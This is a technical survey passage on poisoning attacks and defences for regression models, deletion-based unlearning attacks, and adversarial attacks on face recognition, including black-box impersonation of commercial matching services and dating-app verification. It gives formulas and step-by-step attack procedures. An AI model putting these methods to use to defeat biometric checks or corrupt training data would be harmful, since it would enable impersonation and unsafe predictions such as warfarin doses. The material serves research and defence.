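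With many features, the attacker follows the gradient of $W$ with respect to each poisoned point $x_c$. This requires knowing how the trained parameters change when the point moves. At the end of training, the gradient of $L$ with respect to $\theta$ is zero, and it must still be zero after the point has moved slightly and the model has adjusted. Differentiating that condition gives

$$\nabla_{x_c}\theta^{T} = -\,\nabla_{x_c}\nabla_{\theta}L\ \big(\nabla_{\theta}^{2}L\big)^{-1}$$

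The computation needed to solve this system grows with the cube of the number of parameters, which makes solving it impractical for large neural networks. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes an alternative called back-gradient descent, which approximates the gradient without solving the inner problem exactly.

Gradient methods can stop at a local optimum instead of the best solution overall. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues also tried to find the best solution with Gurobi, a commercial solver, but this worked only with a single poisoned point and at most two features of each type. The damage that optimised attacks cause in experiments is therefore a lower limit on what the same number of poisoned points could do.

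### Choosing the label as well as the features

When poisoning a classifier, an attacker typically gives a training point a wrong label from a fixed set of classes, then adjusts only its features. In regression, the label is a number, so the attacker can adjust it in the same way as the features. Jagielski and colleagues were the first to optimise the features and label together.

The attack by Jagielski and colleagues starts with copies of randomly chosen training records. It replaces each label $y$, scaled to between 0 and 1, with $1-y$ or with $1-y$ rounded to 0 or 1. It then moves one point at a time along the gradient, keeps every value between 0 and 1, and retrains the model after each move. It stops when $W$ no longer rises noticeably. Jagielski and colleagues tried several versions and call the best one for each model and data set OptP.

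They tested it on 1,400 records from each of three data sets: house sales, interest rates on peer-to-peer loans, and patients' doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. The poisoning rate, which is the attacker's share of the training set, ranged from 4% to 20%.

Against lasso on the house data, with a poisoning rate of 20%, an older attack adapted from classification produced a mean squared error of 0.054. It started with labels of $1-y$ and changed only the features. Starting from rounded labels instead raised the error to 0.172. The best version also changed the labels and measured $W$ on separate validation records. It reached 0.369, a typical error of about 60% of the whole price range. Using validation records accounts for part of this gain, since the same version reached only 0.052 when $W$ was measured on the training data. On the loan data, the best attack reached 0.038, compared with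 0.027 for the older one. A linear model fits those interest rates poorly even without an attack, so there was less accuracy to lose.

At a poisoning rate of 20%, the attack on lasso changed the predicted warfarin dose by at least 93% for three-quarters of patients and by at least 359% for a tenth of them. At a rate of 8%, it changed the dose by at least 75% for half the patients.

Jagielski and colleagues also designed a statistical attack, StatP, that needs much less knowledge. The attacker estimates the mean and covariance of the training data, draws points from a normal distribution with those values, and rounds every feature to 0 or 1. The attacker then queries the model at each point and sets the label to whichever extreme, 0 or 1, is further from the prediction. StatP was usually somewhat less damaging than OptP, although it did 11% better against lasso on the loan data. On the house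 data, StatP took about a tenth of a second, while OptP took more than five minutes.

Other researchers have varied what the attacker controls. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues optimised categorical features, such as a house's neighbourhood, which earlier attacks had either left fixed or rounded after optimisation. With all features included, this raised the error on test data by 1% to 6% compared with an attack on the numerical features alone. On the house data with a ridge penalty of 0.1, the increase was 11% to 31%. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) limits the attacker to altering the labels of real records, within a budget, and the attack still worsens predictions on data the attacker has not seen.

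### The TRIM defence

Jagielski and colleagues' defence, TRIM, looks for a subset of the training data that a single model fits well. If the developer expects $n$ clean points among $N$, TRIM works as follows:

1. Pick $n$ points at random and fit the model to them.
2. Compute the model's error on all $N$ points and keep the $n$ points with the smallest errors.
3. Refit the model to those points.
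4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops falling.

The loss falls in every round except the last, and there are finitely many subsets, so the procedure always ends. Wen, Zhao and colleagues object in *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (2020) that the number of rounds could be exponential in the worst case. In Jagielski and colleagues' experiments, the number never exceeded a few dozen.

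TRIM also has a guarantee for ordinary least squares, but it applies only to the best possible choice of subset and model, which TRIM may not find. Let $r$ be the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean ones. The best choice fits at least a share $1-r$ of the clean points with a mean squared error no more than $1/(1-r)$ times that of a model trained on clean data. With one poisoned point for every five clean ones, the share is 80% and the factor is 1.25. The guarantee does not limit the error on the remaining clean points.

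In the experiments, TRIM did better than the guarantee. Its error stayed within 1% of the unpoisoned model's or below it, while older defences often failed. On the house data, OptP multiplied ridge regression's error by 60. Huber regression, which counts large errors in proportion to their size instead of their square, made the error another 3.3 times larger. RANSAC, which fits models to random samples and discards the points that disagree, reduced the error to 4.7 times the original. But Jagielski and colleagues gave TRIM the exact number of poisoned points, which a real developer would not know.

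Wen and colleagues' own defence, Proda, fits models to many small random groups of points, so that at least one group is likely to contain no poison. It refits each model to the points closest to it, then keeps the set with the lowest error. If 20% of the data is poisoned, 29 groups of five points reduce the chance of having no clean group to one in 100,000. With groups of 50, the same odds would require more than 800,000 groups. A group needs at least one more point than there are features, so Proda is practical only for data with few features. Wen and colleagues tested it on data with three to eight.

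### Poisoning 2% of a warfarin data set

Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020) asked in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* what a single dishonest contributor could do. A consortium of 59 contributors assembled the warfarin data, so each supplied 1.7% on average. The dose matters because too much warfarin causes bleeding and too little allows clots.

Their attack, Flip, requires no access to the model. Using a smaller data set of the same kind, the attacker selects the records whose labels are furthest from one end of the plausible range and moves each label to that end, leaving the features unchanged. Müller and colleagues designed Flip partly because StatP fails against nonlinear models. StatP puts its points in corners where real records rarely lie, and a flexible model can fit them without changing its predictions elsewhere. Adding 10% StatP points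 raised a neural network's error only from 0.051 to 0.055. Flip's false labels contradict real records with similar features, so the model cannot fit both.

The table gives the mean absolute error in milligrams of warfarin per week. A dose is acceptable if it is within 20% of the patient's true therapeutic dose.

| Model | Clean data | 2% poison | 2% poison, with iTrim | Change in patients with acceptable doses, without iTrim |
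|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 8.49 | 11.20 | 8.49 | −22% |
| Ridge regression | 8.49 | 10.99 | 8.51 | −22% |
| Neural network | 10.05 | 12.33 | 9.86 | −11% |
| Huber regression | 8.40 | 8.46 | 8.41 | +1% |

Across the seven models tested, the median error rose from 8.49 to 11.07, and the number of patients with an acceptable predicted dose fell by a median of 21%, though no patient received the predicted doses.

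Huber regression barely changed under Flip, although it had failed badly against OptP. This is probably because Flip's points have ordinary features and extreme labels, and Huber's loss limits the pull of a large label error. The loss does not limit the extra pull of extreme features, which OptP can also choose.

TRIM needs to know the poisoning rate, which the developer may have to guess. A guess that is too low leaves poison in the data, while one that is too high makes TRIM discard clean records and worsens the model. The iTrim defence in the table estimates the rate by running TRIM with increasing guesses and recording the training loss each time. The loss drops steeply while poisoned points remain and then flattens out, so iTrim takes the first guess at which the loss barely differs from that of the previous guess. On 26 data sets, with both defences allowing for up to 14% poison, iTrim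 consistently resulted in a lower error than TRIM.

The loss curve bends because Flip's points have enormous errors. If an attacker used points with ordinary errors, the curve would have no bend for iTrim to detect.

### Trading damage for stealth

In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier attacks were unrealistic because they ignored the risk of detection. A developer who notices the poison may discard the whole training set, and defences that reject extreme values can catch points like those of OptP and StatP. A careful attacker would therefore prefer many mildly false points to a few extreme ones. The paper allows poisoning rates of up to 45%, far above the usual limit of 20%, because a factory's sensors often come from a few suppliers and share the same vulnerabilities.

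Their attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defence, and maximises

$$\alpha\, L(D_{val}, w^{*}) - (1-\alpha)\, R(D_p)$$

Here $w^{*}$ stands for the weights after training on the poisoned data, so the first term is the damage, measured on clean validation records. $R$ is the risk of detection. The attacker cares only about damage at $\alpha = 1$ and mostly about stealth at $\alpha = 0.1$.

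A penalty on a point's distance from the clean regression line would pull the poison onto the line itself, where it does almost no harm. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues instead use two copies of the clean line, one shifted up and one shifted down by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the clean model's errors. $R$ is the product of the poisoned points' losses on the two shifted lines. For a single point at a distance $d$ from the clean line, it is proportional to

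$$(d^2 - \sigma^2)^2$$

The penalty is zero at one standard deviation from the clean line, where many unpoisoned points also lie. At three standard deviations, it is 64 times as large as on the clean line. The paper describes the function as penalising points near the two shifted lines, but under the formula the penalty is zero on those lines.

The damage and risk terms can differ greatly in scale, and in early trials the poisoning points jumped from extreme positions to the middle of the clean data as $\alpha$ fell. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues therefore divide the risk by its largest value in an attack with $\alpha = 1$, and the damage by the model's error before the current batch of poison was added. After this change, the points moved inwards gradually. The attack finds the points by running a few dozen training steps and computing gradients backwards through them, a method that also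 works for neural networks.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested attacks on four data sets, which covered loan interest rates, heart disease, Boston house prices and household appliance energy use and had between 253 and 9,868 training records. They attacked linear regression on all four, and neural networks with two small hidden layers on the loan and heart data. Without a defence, stealthier attacks did less damage, and the attacks harmed the neural networks more than the linear models.

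They then added TRIM, Huber regression and SEVER, which removes points whose loss gradients are outliers. Against the stealthiest attacks, most of these defences left the model less accurate than no defence. Even when $\alpha$ was 1, some helped only at low poisoning rates, such as below 15%.

### How a defence can make a model worse

Suppose a model predicts the same number for every input. Its training data has 70 clean labels spread evenly between −1 and 1, so it should predict 0. If an attacker adds 30 false labels at 0.8, a model without a defence predicts the average of all 100 labels, 0.24.

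Now suppose TRIM is given the correct number of poisoned points, starts from a prediction of 0.24 and keeps the 70 closest labels. It keeps all 30 false labels and discards the clean ones furthest away, most of them at the low end. The remaining labels average 0.48. In the next round TRIM discards only low labels, and the prediction settles at about 0.59, where the error is more than twice what it would be without a defence.

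In an example with a sloping line, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found that TRIM began to miss poisoned points at a poisoning rate of about 24%, even though they too had told it how many there were. They believe the fitted line shifts so far towards the poisoned points that the clean points have larger errors.

SEVER has a similar weakness. For squared error, the gradient of a point's loss is proportional to its error, so a poisoned point close to the fitted line does not stand out unless its features are extreme. Huber regression keeps every point but reduces the influence of clean points far from the line, while leaving nearby poisoned points with their full influence.

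Part of the harm in Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' experiments came from having TRIM and SEVER reject 40% of the training points at every poisoning rate. When only 10% of the data is poisoned, this discards at least a third of the clean records, and Müller and colleagues had already shown that overestimating the poisoning rate raises the error. The comparison did not include iTrim, which would have set its own rejection rate.

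### BayesClean

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' own defence, BayesClean, doesn't require a guess at the poisoning rate. It uses Bayesian linear regression, which gives a range of plausible weights instead of a single set. For an input $x$, the model predicts a mean and a variance:

$$\sigma_*^2 = \beta^{-1} + x^{T}\Sigma\, x$$

The first term is the noise in the labels, which the method estimates from the training data. The second is the uncertainty about the weights, described by their covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Poisoned points that don't fit the pattern in the clean data raise the noise estimate, so the predictive variance grows as more of them are added.

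BayesClean accepts points within $0.5\sigma_*$ of the predicted mean, flags those between $0.5\sigma_*$ and $1.5\sigma_*$ for inspection, and rejects the rest. In their experiments, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also rejected the flagged points. BayesClean was competitive with the other defences at low poisoning rates and better than most above 20% to 30%, including against stealthy attacks. Another defence, DUTI, also did well on most data sets, but it requires a small set of records known to be clean. On neural networks, BayesClean was competitive in most cases, but the defences often made the model worse.

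The tested version of BayesClean would discard about 62% of a completely clean data set if the errors followed a normal distribution, because only about 38% of them would fall within its cutoff of half a standard deviation.

BayesClean's accepted band is also centred on the poisoned model's prediction. In the example with the constant, the band would run from about −0.06 to 0.54, which excludes all 30 false labels, but the genuine labels inside it still average about 0.24. BayesClean would therefore avoid the extra damage TRIM does there, but it would not undo the attack.

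BayesClean may also have done well because its cut-off suited this attack. The stealth penalty draws poisoned points to one standard deviation from the clean line, and BayesClean's cut-off is half a standard deviation. An attacker who knew the cut-off could place points closer to the line, though each would do somewhat less damage. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues did not test such an attacker. Proda used groups of five points on data with 13 to 88 features, too few points to determine a linear model, so its results are a poor guide to how the two defences compare.

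The text describes a band around the predicted mean, $\mu_*$, but the printed rule compares the size of the label, $|y|$, with $|\mu_* + 0.5\sigma_*|$. If the mean is −1 and the standard deviation, $\sigma_*$, is 1, the printed rule rejects a label of exactly −1, even though that label equals the mean.

### Attacks by deletion request

An attacker can also distort a model's predictions by having honest data removed. Machine unlearning removes a person's records from a trained model on request, ideally leaving the model as if it had been retrained without them. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Attacks for Regression Learning*, use such requests to change the prediction for one chosen target. Their attack, UnAR, identifies the training records that most influence that prediction and gets the model to unlearn them. These records generally lie far from the regression plane. In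 tests on five public data sets, removing 0.5% of the data could shift predictions by more than 35%.

An effect this large is possible because least squares gives unusual records so much weight. Suppose a model values houses in proportion to floor area, and its data consist of 199 houses of 1,000 square feet that sold for $100,000 each and one estate of 20,000 square feet that sold for $1 million. The model values a 1,000-square-foot house at about $66,600. If the estate's owner has the estate's record deleted, which removes 0.5% of the data, that valuation rises by about half, to $100,000.

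Some deletion attacks begin before training. *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes preconditioned attacks, in which the attacker may, for example, supply data that suppress an attack and later ask for their removal. *Unlearn and Burn* (2024) considers requests to delete records that were never in the training set, which can ruin a model if the developer does not check the requests. Deletion can also harm the person who asks for it. In *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (2024), Bertran, Tang and colleagues recovered deleted records almost perfectly from the way deletion changed a linear regression model.

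A developer could block requests to delete invented records by checking each request against the training set. The UnAR attack uses requests to delete real records, which would pass this check, so the developer would also have to measure how much each deletion changes the model's predictions.

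## How a face image is altered to change a match

A digital attack on face matching alters the image file that the system receives, without changing the model or its training data. Because the attacker submits the file directly, the alteration doesn't have to work after being printed or photographed, or under different lighting.

### Dodging and impersonation as formulas

Let $f$ be the network that turns a face image into an embedding, $x$ the attacker's photograph and $\tau$ the match threshold. To dodge a match with $r$, another photograph of the same person, the attacker solves

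$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \cos\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(r)\big)$$

and succeeds if the similarity falls below $\tau$. To impersonate the person in photograph $t$, the attacker solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \cos\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(t)\big)$$

and succeeds if the similarity rises above $\tau$. Some attacks use a distance instead. Zhou, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, scale both embeddings to length 1 and minimise the distance between them. The squared distance then equals $2 - 2\cos$, so the solution is the same.

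The network in these formulas is a regression model with many outputs, often 512 of them. It assigns no labels, and a small perturbation moves its output by approximately $J\delta$, as in the attacks on autoencoders. Only movement that changes the angle between the two embeddings helps the attacker. If $a$ and $b$ are the embeddings of the altered and comparison images, scaled to length 1, and $c$ is their cosine similarity, the gradient is

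$$\nabla_x c = \frac{1}{\|f(x)\|}\, J^T (b - c\,a)$$

The vector $b - c\,a$ is the part of $b$ perpendicular to $a$. An impersonator follows the score's gradient to raise the score, and a dodger moves against it to lower the score. For a fixed comparison photograph, the score is a single number, so FGSM and PGD can use its gradient directly.

An attack succeeds only if it moves the score across the match threshold. If the threshold is 0.40, lowering a score from 0.62 to 0.45 fails, but lowering it to 0.39 succeeds.

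A dodger may not have the photograph that the system will use for comparison, so some attacks push the altered image away from its original. At the start, $a$ and $b$ are equal and the gradient is zero, as it is when a regression attacker uses $f(x)$ in place of the true answer. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (Croft, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for one such attack, LowKey, which also compares the original with a blurred copy of the altered image. Blurring changes the embedding before any perturbation is added, so the attack has a gradient to follow from the start. An impersonator doesn't face the zero-gradient problem, because the comparison photograph shows someone else.

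### Turning an embedding through an angle

A system with a cosine similarity threshold of 0.4 matches two faces if the angle between their embeddings is less than about 66.4 degrees. If the embeddings of two photographs of one man are 50 degrees apart, he must alter one photograph enough to widen the angle by about 16.4 degrees to dodge a match. If the embedding of a stranger's photograph is 90 degrees from the man's, the stranger must narrow the angle by about 23.6 degrees to impersonate him.

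The stranger must also turn the embedding towards one particular face, while the dodger can choose from many directions. A turn of 16.4 degrees is enough for the dodger only if the embedding moves directly away from that of the comparison photograph. A sideways turn, at right angles to both embeddings, also works if it reaches 51.5 degrees, which lowers the similarity to cos 50° × cos 51.5°, or about 0.40. For the stranger, a sideways turn of any size leaves the similarity at zero. In 512 dimensions almost every random direction is close to sideways, so a random change does little to help the stranger.

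Real systems use different match thresholds. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, say that many systems accept two faces as a match if the angle between their embeddings is at most 70 degrees, a cosine similarity of at least 0.34. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking High Confidence*, estimated that four open-source models falsely match one pair of strangers in a million at thresholds between 0.52 and 0.55, or 56 to 59 degrees. If a stranger's embedding starts 90 degrees from the target's, it has to turn by 20 degrees to match at the 70-degree threshold and by 31 to 34 degrees at the stricter ones.

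### What the attacker knows

An attacker who has the network can follow the gradient directly. Kilany and Mahfouz also describe semi-white-box attacks, in which the attacker needs the target network only while training a generator that produces altered faces.

Other attackers steal stored embeddings, perhaps in a data breach, and train a network to turn them back into faces. An attacker without embeddings may still see similarity scores. *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (2025) describes an attack that uses these scores to refine a candidate face repeatedly. It adjusts the face along eigenfaces, the main patterns by which faces in a public data set differ. Older score-based attacks listed in *Breaking High Confidence* used between 4,000 and 50,000 queries.

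An attacker who can see the match score can tell whether a change to the image helped, even if the score stays on the same side of the threshold. Most small changes don't alter the answer of a system that returns only "accept" or "reject", so the attacker cannot tell whether they helped.

### Searching with only accept or reject

Dong, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, attacked face recognition under this restriction, and they knew of no earlier attempt. Their method starts with an image that already gets the answer the attacker wants and gradually makes it look like the attacker's own photograph:

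1. Start with the target's photograph for impersonation, or random noise for dodging.
2. Draw a random change on a coarse grid of 45 × 45 pixels in three colours. Keep a twentieth of the values, set the rest to zero, and enlarge the grid to the full 112 × 112 image.
3. Add a small pull towards the attacker's photograph.
4. Submit the result. Keep it if the system still gives the desired answer and the image is closer to the attacker's photograph than before. Otherwise discard it.
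5. After a success, favour the grid positions that the successful change used, and allow larger changes there.

The method increases the pull when more than a fifth of recent attempts succeed and reduces it when fewer do.

Without the pull toward the attacker's photograph, the search would make little progress. A random change to an image with 37,632 values is almost at right angles to the line back to that photograph, so it rarely brings the image closer. Dong and colleagues prove an upper limit on the chance that such a step succeeds. With their step size and no learned preferences, the limit is about one in 35,000.

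Every image the search keeps fools the system, so Dong and colleagues measured the size of the remaining change instead of a success rate. They attacked three networks (SphereFace, CosFace and ArcFace) using 500 pairs of photographs for dodging and 500 for impersonation, all from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard test set. For impersonation on ArcFace, the typical change per pixel was about 12 brightness levels out of 255 after 1,000 queries, 2.8 after 5,000 and 1.6 after 10,000. At 5,000 queries, the mean squared change was less than a thirtieth of the next best method's on all three networks. The advantage was mainly speed, since an older method that moves randomly along the decision boundary was nearly as good after 100,000 queries.

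Dong and colleagues also attacked a commercial service run by Tencent, using ten pairs from LFW. They turned the score it returned into a yes-or-no answer with a threshold of 90. With up to 10,000 queries per pair, the typical change was about 13 levels, eight times the change on ArcFace with the same number of queries. Ten pairs are too few for a precise comparison, but this service was clearly harder to attack than the open networks.

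### Why perturbations transfer or fail to transfer

A transfer attack works only if the surrogate and target models respond to a perturbation in the same way, and often they don't. Zhou and colleagues compare the problem with overfitting. Attacking varied models helps a perturbation work on new models, just as training on varied examples helps a model handle new examples.

Diverse Parameters Augmentation turns one surrogate network into many. It trains the surrogate further from its published parameters, trains a second copy from random ones, and saves networks from several stages of both runs. Each network needs a new "head", the final layer that sorts faces into training identities, because developers usually publish a network without it. The attack then reduces the distance between the altered face's embedding and the target's, averaged across all the saved networks. At each step, it also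 shifts the networks' internal features in the direction that hinders the attack, so the perturbation has to work under harder conditions.

The table gives impersonation success rates on LFW for attacks built using MobileFace, a small network. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 10 brightness levels (the L-infinity budget), and each target model's threshold allowed one false match in 1,000.

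| Surrogates | IR152 | IRSE50 | FaceNet | Adversarially trained targets, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileFace alone | 5.3% | 73.4% | 7.5% | 5.2% |
| MobileFace and the final network from each run | 20.3% | 86.7% | 33.6% | 17.8% |
| Networks from several stages of both runs | 35.9% | 91.3% | 67.9% | 32.9% |
| The same networks, with hindering shifts | 67.7% | 98.2% | 90.8% | 59.0% |

Even the plain attack fooled IRSE50 in 73.4% of cases, so that network must respond to perturbations much like MobileFace. An average over several targets can therefore look high because one of them closely resembles the surrogate.

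The best rival attack, which randomly resizes and pads the image at each step, reached 18.4% on IR152 and 32.9% on FaceNet. It lacked the extra surrogates and the training data needed to make them, which probably explains part of the gap. But extra surrogates alone don't guarantee success. LGV, an older attack that also collects networks during further training, but only from the published parameters, reached 4.8% and 15.7% respectively.

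### Cropping and resizing

A perturbation can fail even if the surrogate is an exact copy of the target network. If the attacker crops or resizes the face differently from the target system, the perturbation is built for a slightly different image.

Croft and colleagues isolated this effect by using ArcFace as both surrogate and target and varying only the face detector or the resizing method. They ran three dodging attacks on 3,000 high-resolution photographs of 300 people from the CelebA-HQ data set, at thresholds that allowed 5% false matches. When attacker and system used the same detector, at least 99% of attacks succeeded. The success rate of one attack, LowKey, fell to 22% when the attacker used the MediaPipe or Centerface detector and the system used OpenCV. Attacks built with MTCNN still succeeded at least 98% of the time against systems using YOLO or RetinaFace, which crop faces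 much as MTCNN does.

Success rates for different target detectors are not directly comparable, because Croft and colleagues set a separate threshold for each. When LowKey's attacker used MTCNN, the attack succeeded 96% of the time on a system with the Dlib detector and 66% on one with OpenCV, even though the average similarity between original and altered photographs was higher on the Dlib system (0.56 versus 0.39).

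The perturbation can also change the attacker's own crop. In the main experiments, the system reused the crop from the original photograph, but a real system would detect the face again in the altered one. When Croft and colleagues did this with MTCNN and changed nothing else, the new box overlapped the old one by about 94%, and LowKey's attack weakened, with its average similarity rising from −0.58 to −0.30.

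Resizing mattered much less, except that the MIM attack almost entirely failed when it used nearest-neighbour resizing, leaving similarities of 0.87 to 0.99. This may be partly because nearest-neighbour resizing copies some pixels and ignores the ones between them, so the attacker gets no gradient for most of a large photograph.

To make attacks less sensitive to cropping, Croft and colleagues averaged the loss over nine versions of each image, five from different detectors and four from different resizings. This raised LowKey's success against OpenCV from 66% to 90%. The detectors in the test came from the same collection as those used to build the attack, so the experiment doesn't show how well the attack would work against a detector outside that collection.

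These dodging rates cannot be compared with Zhou and colleagues' impersonation rates, because a threshold that accepts 5% of strangers makes dodging harder and would make impersonation easier.

### Building a face from 100 scores

An attacker can generate a new face instead of adding a perturbation to a photograph. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* describes how to make a face that a recognition system matches to a chosen person, even though it looks like someone else, possibly of a different gender.

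The attack relies on the geometry of face embeddings, which lie on a sphere when scaled to length 1. Kim and colleagues argue that faces with a shared attribute, such as being male, largely fill a smaller sphere inside it. If the full sphere has $d$ dimensions and the smaller one has $k$, the squared cosine similarity between a random embedding and the nearest point on the smaller sphere averages $k/d$. With $k = 100$ and $d = 512$, the typical similarity is about 0.44, an angle of 64 degrees. This angle is within a 70-degree match threshold, so a male face that matches a given woman should usually exist.

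To find it, the attacker collects photographs of men, embeds them with a surrogate model and computes the 100 directions in which the embeddings vary most. An inverse model, a network that generates a face from an embedding, turns each direction into a face. The attacker has the target system score each face against the woman's photograph, and these scores locate her embedding along the 100 directions. The attacker then combines the directions in the surrogate, weighting them based on the scores, and the inverse model generates the resulting face.

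The attacker chooses all the queries in advance, so they don't show the series of small adjustments that could let a service detect an iterative attack. The attack takes 100 queries per person. It also needs the scores for all 4,950 pairs among the 100 faces, to correct for differences between the surrogate and the target, but the attacker collects these only once for each system.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on CompareFaces, Amazon's face-matching service, which returns a confidence score. Success required both a match and the chosen gender. On LFW at the default threshold of 80 out of 100, the attack succeeded for 91.5% of women with generated male faces and 86.5% of men with generated female faces. The rates were 71.8% and 60.2% without the correction, and 48.0% and 23.8% with no queries. At a threshold of 99, which Amazon recommends for law enforcement, the full attack reached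 only 6.0% and 4.5%.

The researchers also made fake profile pictures from their own selfies and registered them on the dating apps Bumble, Badoo and Tinder. The apps compared the pictures with the live researcher and awarded verification badges, even though the pictures differed from the researcher in attributes such as gender. Kim and colleagues don't report how many times they tried or failed, so the test shows that the deception can work but not how often.

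*Breaking High Confidence* adapts this approach to strict thresholds. It divides the error in an older 100-query attack into three parts: the mismatch between the surrogate and target networks, the part of the embedding that lies outside the 100 directions, and the inaccuracy of the inverse model. On one open-source network, the older attack's faces had an average similarity of 0.33 to the target's face, below the threshold of 0.52. Giving the attacker the target network raised the average to 0.46, a perfect inverse model raised it to 0.53, and better directions raised it to 0.64.

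The new attack reduces all three errors by using the scores between the query faces as a correction, taking its directions from a large general set of faces, and introducing a more accurate inverse model called SPNet. The table gives success rates against Amazon's service at a threshold of 99. The CFP-FP test set pairs photographs taken from different angles, and AgeDB pairs photographs taken at different ages.

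| Attack with 100 queries per person | LFW | CFP-FP | AgeDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older attack, repeated on the same version of the service | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Correction and new directions, older inverse model | 56.1% | 60.6% | 63.5% |
| Correction, new directions and SPNet | 92.8% | 95.2% | 96.9% |

The full attack succeeded in 33% to 89% of cases on LFW against three open-source networks, with thresholds set for one false match in a million. The rate was lowest on the network that differed most from the surrogate in design and training data. People often see little resemblance between the generated faces and the target, although some of these faces scored higher than a second genuine photograph of the target.

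The attack success rate on LFW rose from about 5% in 2025 to 92.8% in 2026, at the same threshold on the same service. This rise overstates the improvement because the 2025 attack had to produce a face of a chosen gender, while the 2026 attack could produce any face that matched. Even so, a strict threshold offers far less protection against an attacker who can see scores than its false match rate suggests.

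### Editing a photograph with a diffusion model

An impersonator may instead want a picture that still looks like the original photograph. *Adv-TGD* (Ahmadieh and Karimian, 2026) edits the photograph with the image generator Stable Diffusion. It compresses the photograph, adds a fixed amount of noise and has the generator reconstruct the face. The attack leaves the generator unchanged and trains only a small set of added parameters, separately for each pair of faces. This training runs for 65 steps and takes about a minute and a half on a data-centre graphics processor.

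The main part of the loss uses several surrogate networks:

$$L_{\text{id}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\big\{\tau_k + \Delta - \cos\big(f_k(x'),\, f_k(t)\big),\ 0\big\}$$

Here $x'$ is the edited image, $K$ the number of surrogates, $\tau_k$ the threshold of surrogate $k$ and $\Delta$ a safety margin. Each term drops to zero once the output has moved far enough, like the penalty in Meng and colleagues' attack on drowsiness estimates. Other terms move the embedding from the original person towards the target, penalise remaining similarity to the original person, and keep the face consistent with a written description of the target's photograph. A mask confines the edits to the face.

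Ahmadieh and Karimian took 1,000 photographs from CelebA-HQ and 1,000 from FFHQ, another high-resolution set, and used five target faces for each set. They attacked four networks, each time using the other three as surrogates, at a threshold meant to allow 1% false matches. The average success rate across both sets was 85.9%. It was between 88.8% and 96.2% on IR152, IRSE50 and MobileFace, but only 63.4% on FaceNet, where an earlier diffusion method called DiffAIM did better. On average, 4.3% of unaltered photographs matched their targets, rising to 13.6% for MobileFace on CelebA-HQ. With so few target faces, one that resembles many people can raise the overall rate.

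Zhou and colleagues' 90.8% on FaceNet isn't evidence that their attack is stronger than Adv-TGD, because they used different photographs, a stricter threshold and surrogates derived from a single network. They also limited how much each pixel could change, whereas Adv-TGD does not. Adv-TGD's average PSNR of 28.2 decibels corresponds to a typical change of about 10 brightness levels across the whole picture, the most that Zhou and colleagues allowed for any one pixel.

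Another attack by Ahmadieh and Karimian, *DiffAttack* (2026), should be easier to compare because it uses the same networks, threshold and numbers of photographs. It drops the mask and the written description and edits the whole image because, according to the paper, masks leave visible edges around the face. Its average PSNR was lower, at 24.5 decibels. When Adv-TGD was tested without a mask, the backgrounds became badly distorted.

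*DiffAttack* reports an average success rate of 84.9%, one percentage point below Adv-TGD. However, each of its eight individual rates is about 0.988 times the corresponding Adv-TGD rate. With 1,000 pairs in each set, every rate should be a multiple of 0.1%, but several, such as 87.72%, are not. Separate measurements would be very unlikely to produce this pattern, so the rates are weak evidence of how well the unmasked attack works.

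## Attacks worn or projected in front of a camera

A person walking past a surveillance camera cannot edit the image file. They can only change what the camera records, for example by wearing a printed pattern, painting their face or shining a light. The survey by Wang and colleagues writes the resulting image as

$$x' = (1-M)\cdot x + M\cdot p$$

Here $x$ is the ordinary photograph, $p$ is the pattern, and $M$ is a mask that equals 1 at the pixels the pattern covers and 0 elsewhere. The pattern can have any colours, so the attack is limited by the area it covers, not by how much it changes each pixel. A patch that covers a tenth of a 112 × 112 face image replaces about 1,250 pixels.

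The pattern that reaches the network also differs from the one the attacker designed. Printers distort colours, paper bends around the head, and cameras add blur and noise. The pixels change again when the wearer turns or steps into the shade. A printed design is fixed, so it has to work in many different pictures.

### Averaging, smoothness and printability

Attackers build these difficulties into the objective. For dodging, a typical version is

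$$\min_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\cos(f(x_t),\, f(r))\big] + \lambda_1\,\mathrm{TV}(p) + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{NPS}(p)$$

where $x_t$ is a picture of the wearer with the pattern under condition $t$ and, as in the digital attacks, $r$ is the comparison photograph.

The first term averages the similarity over a set $T$ of poses, distances and lighting conditions. At each step, the attacker pastes the current pattern onto several photographs with random changes in angle, size and brightness, then updates the pattern using the average gradient. *Adversarial Camouflage* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi et al., 2026) describes this technique, called expectation over transformation, as the standard method for attacks that must work in the physical world.

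Suppose the match threshold is 0.40 and an attacker compares patterns under five conditions. One pattern lowers the score to 0.10 when the wearer faces the camera but only to 0.55 in the other four conditions, an average of 0.46. A second pattern lowers it to 0.38 in all five, so it always avoids a match and has a lower average. As with regression attacks, though, the average can be misleading. A third pattern that scores 0.05 twice and 0.45 three times has an even lower average, 0.29, but fails in most conditions.

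The second term, total variation, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p) = \sum_{i,j}\sqrt{(p_{i,j}-p_{i+1,j})^2 + (p_{i,j}-p_{i,j+1})^2}$$

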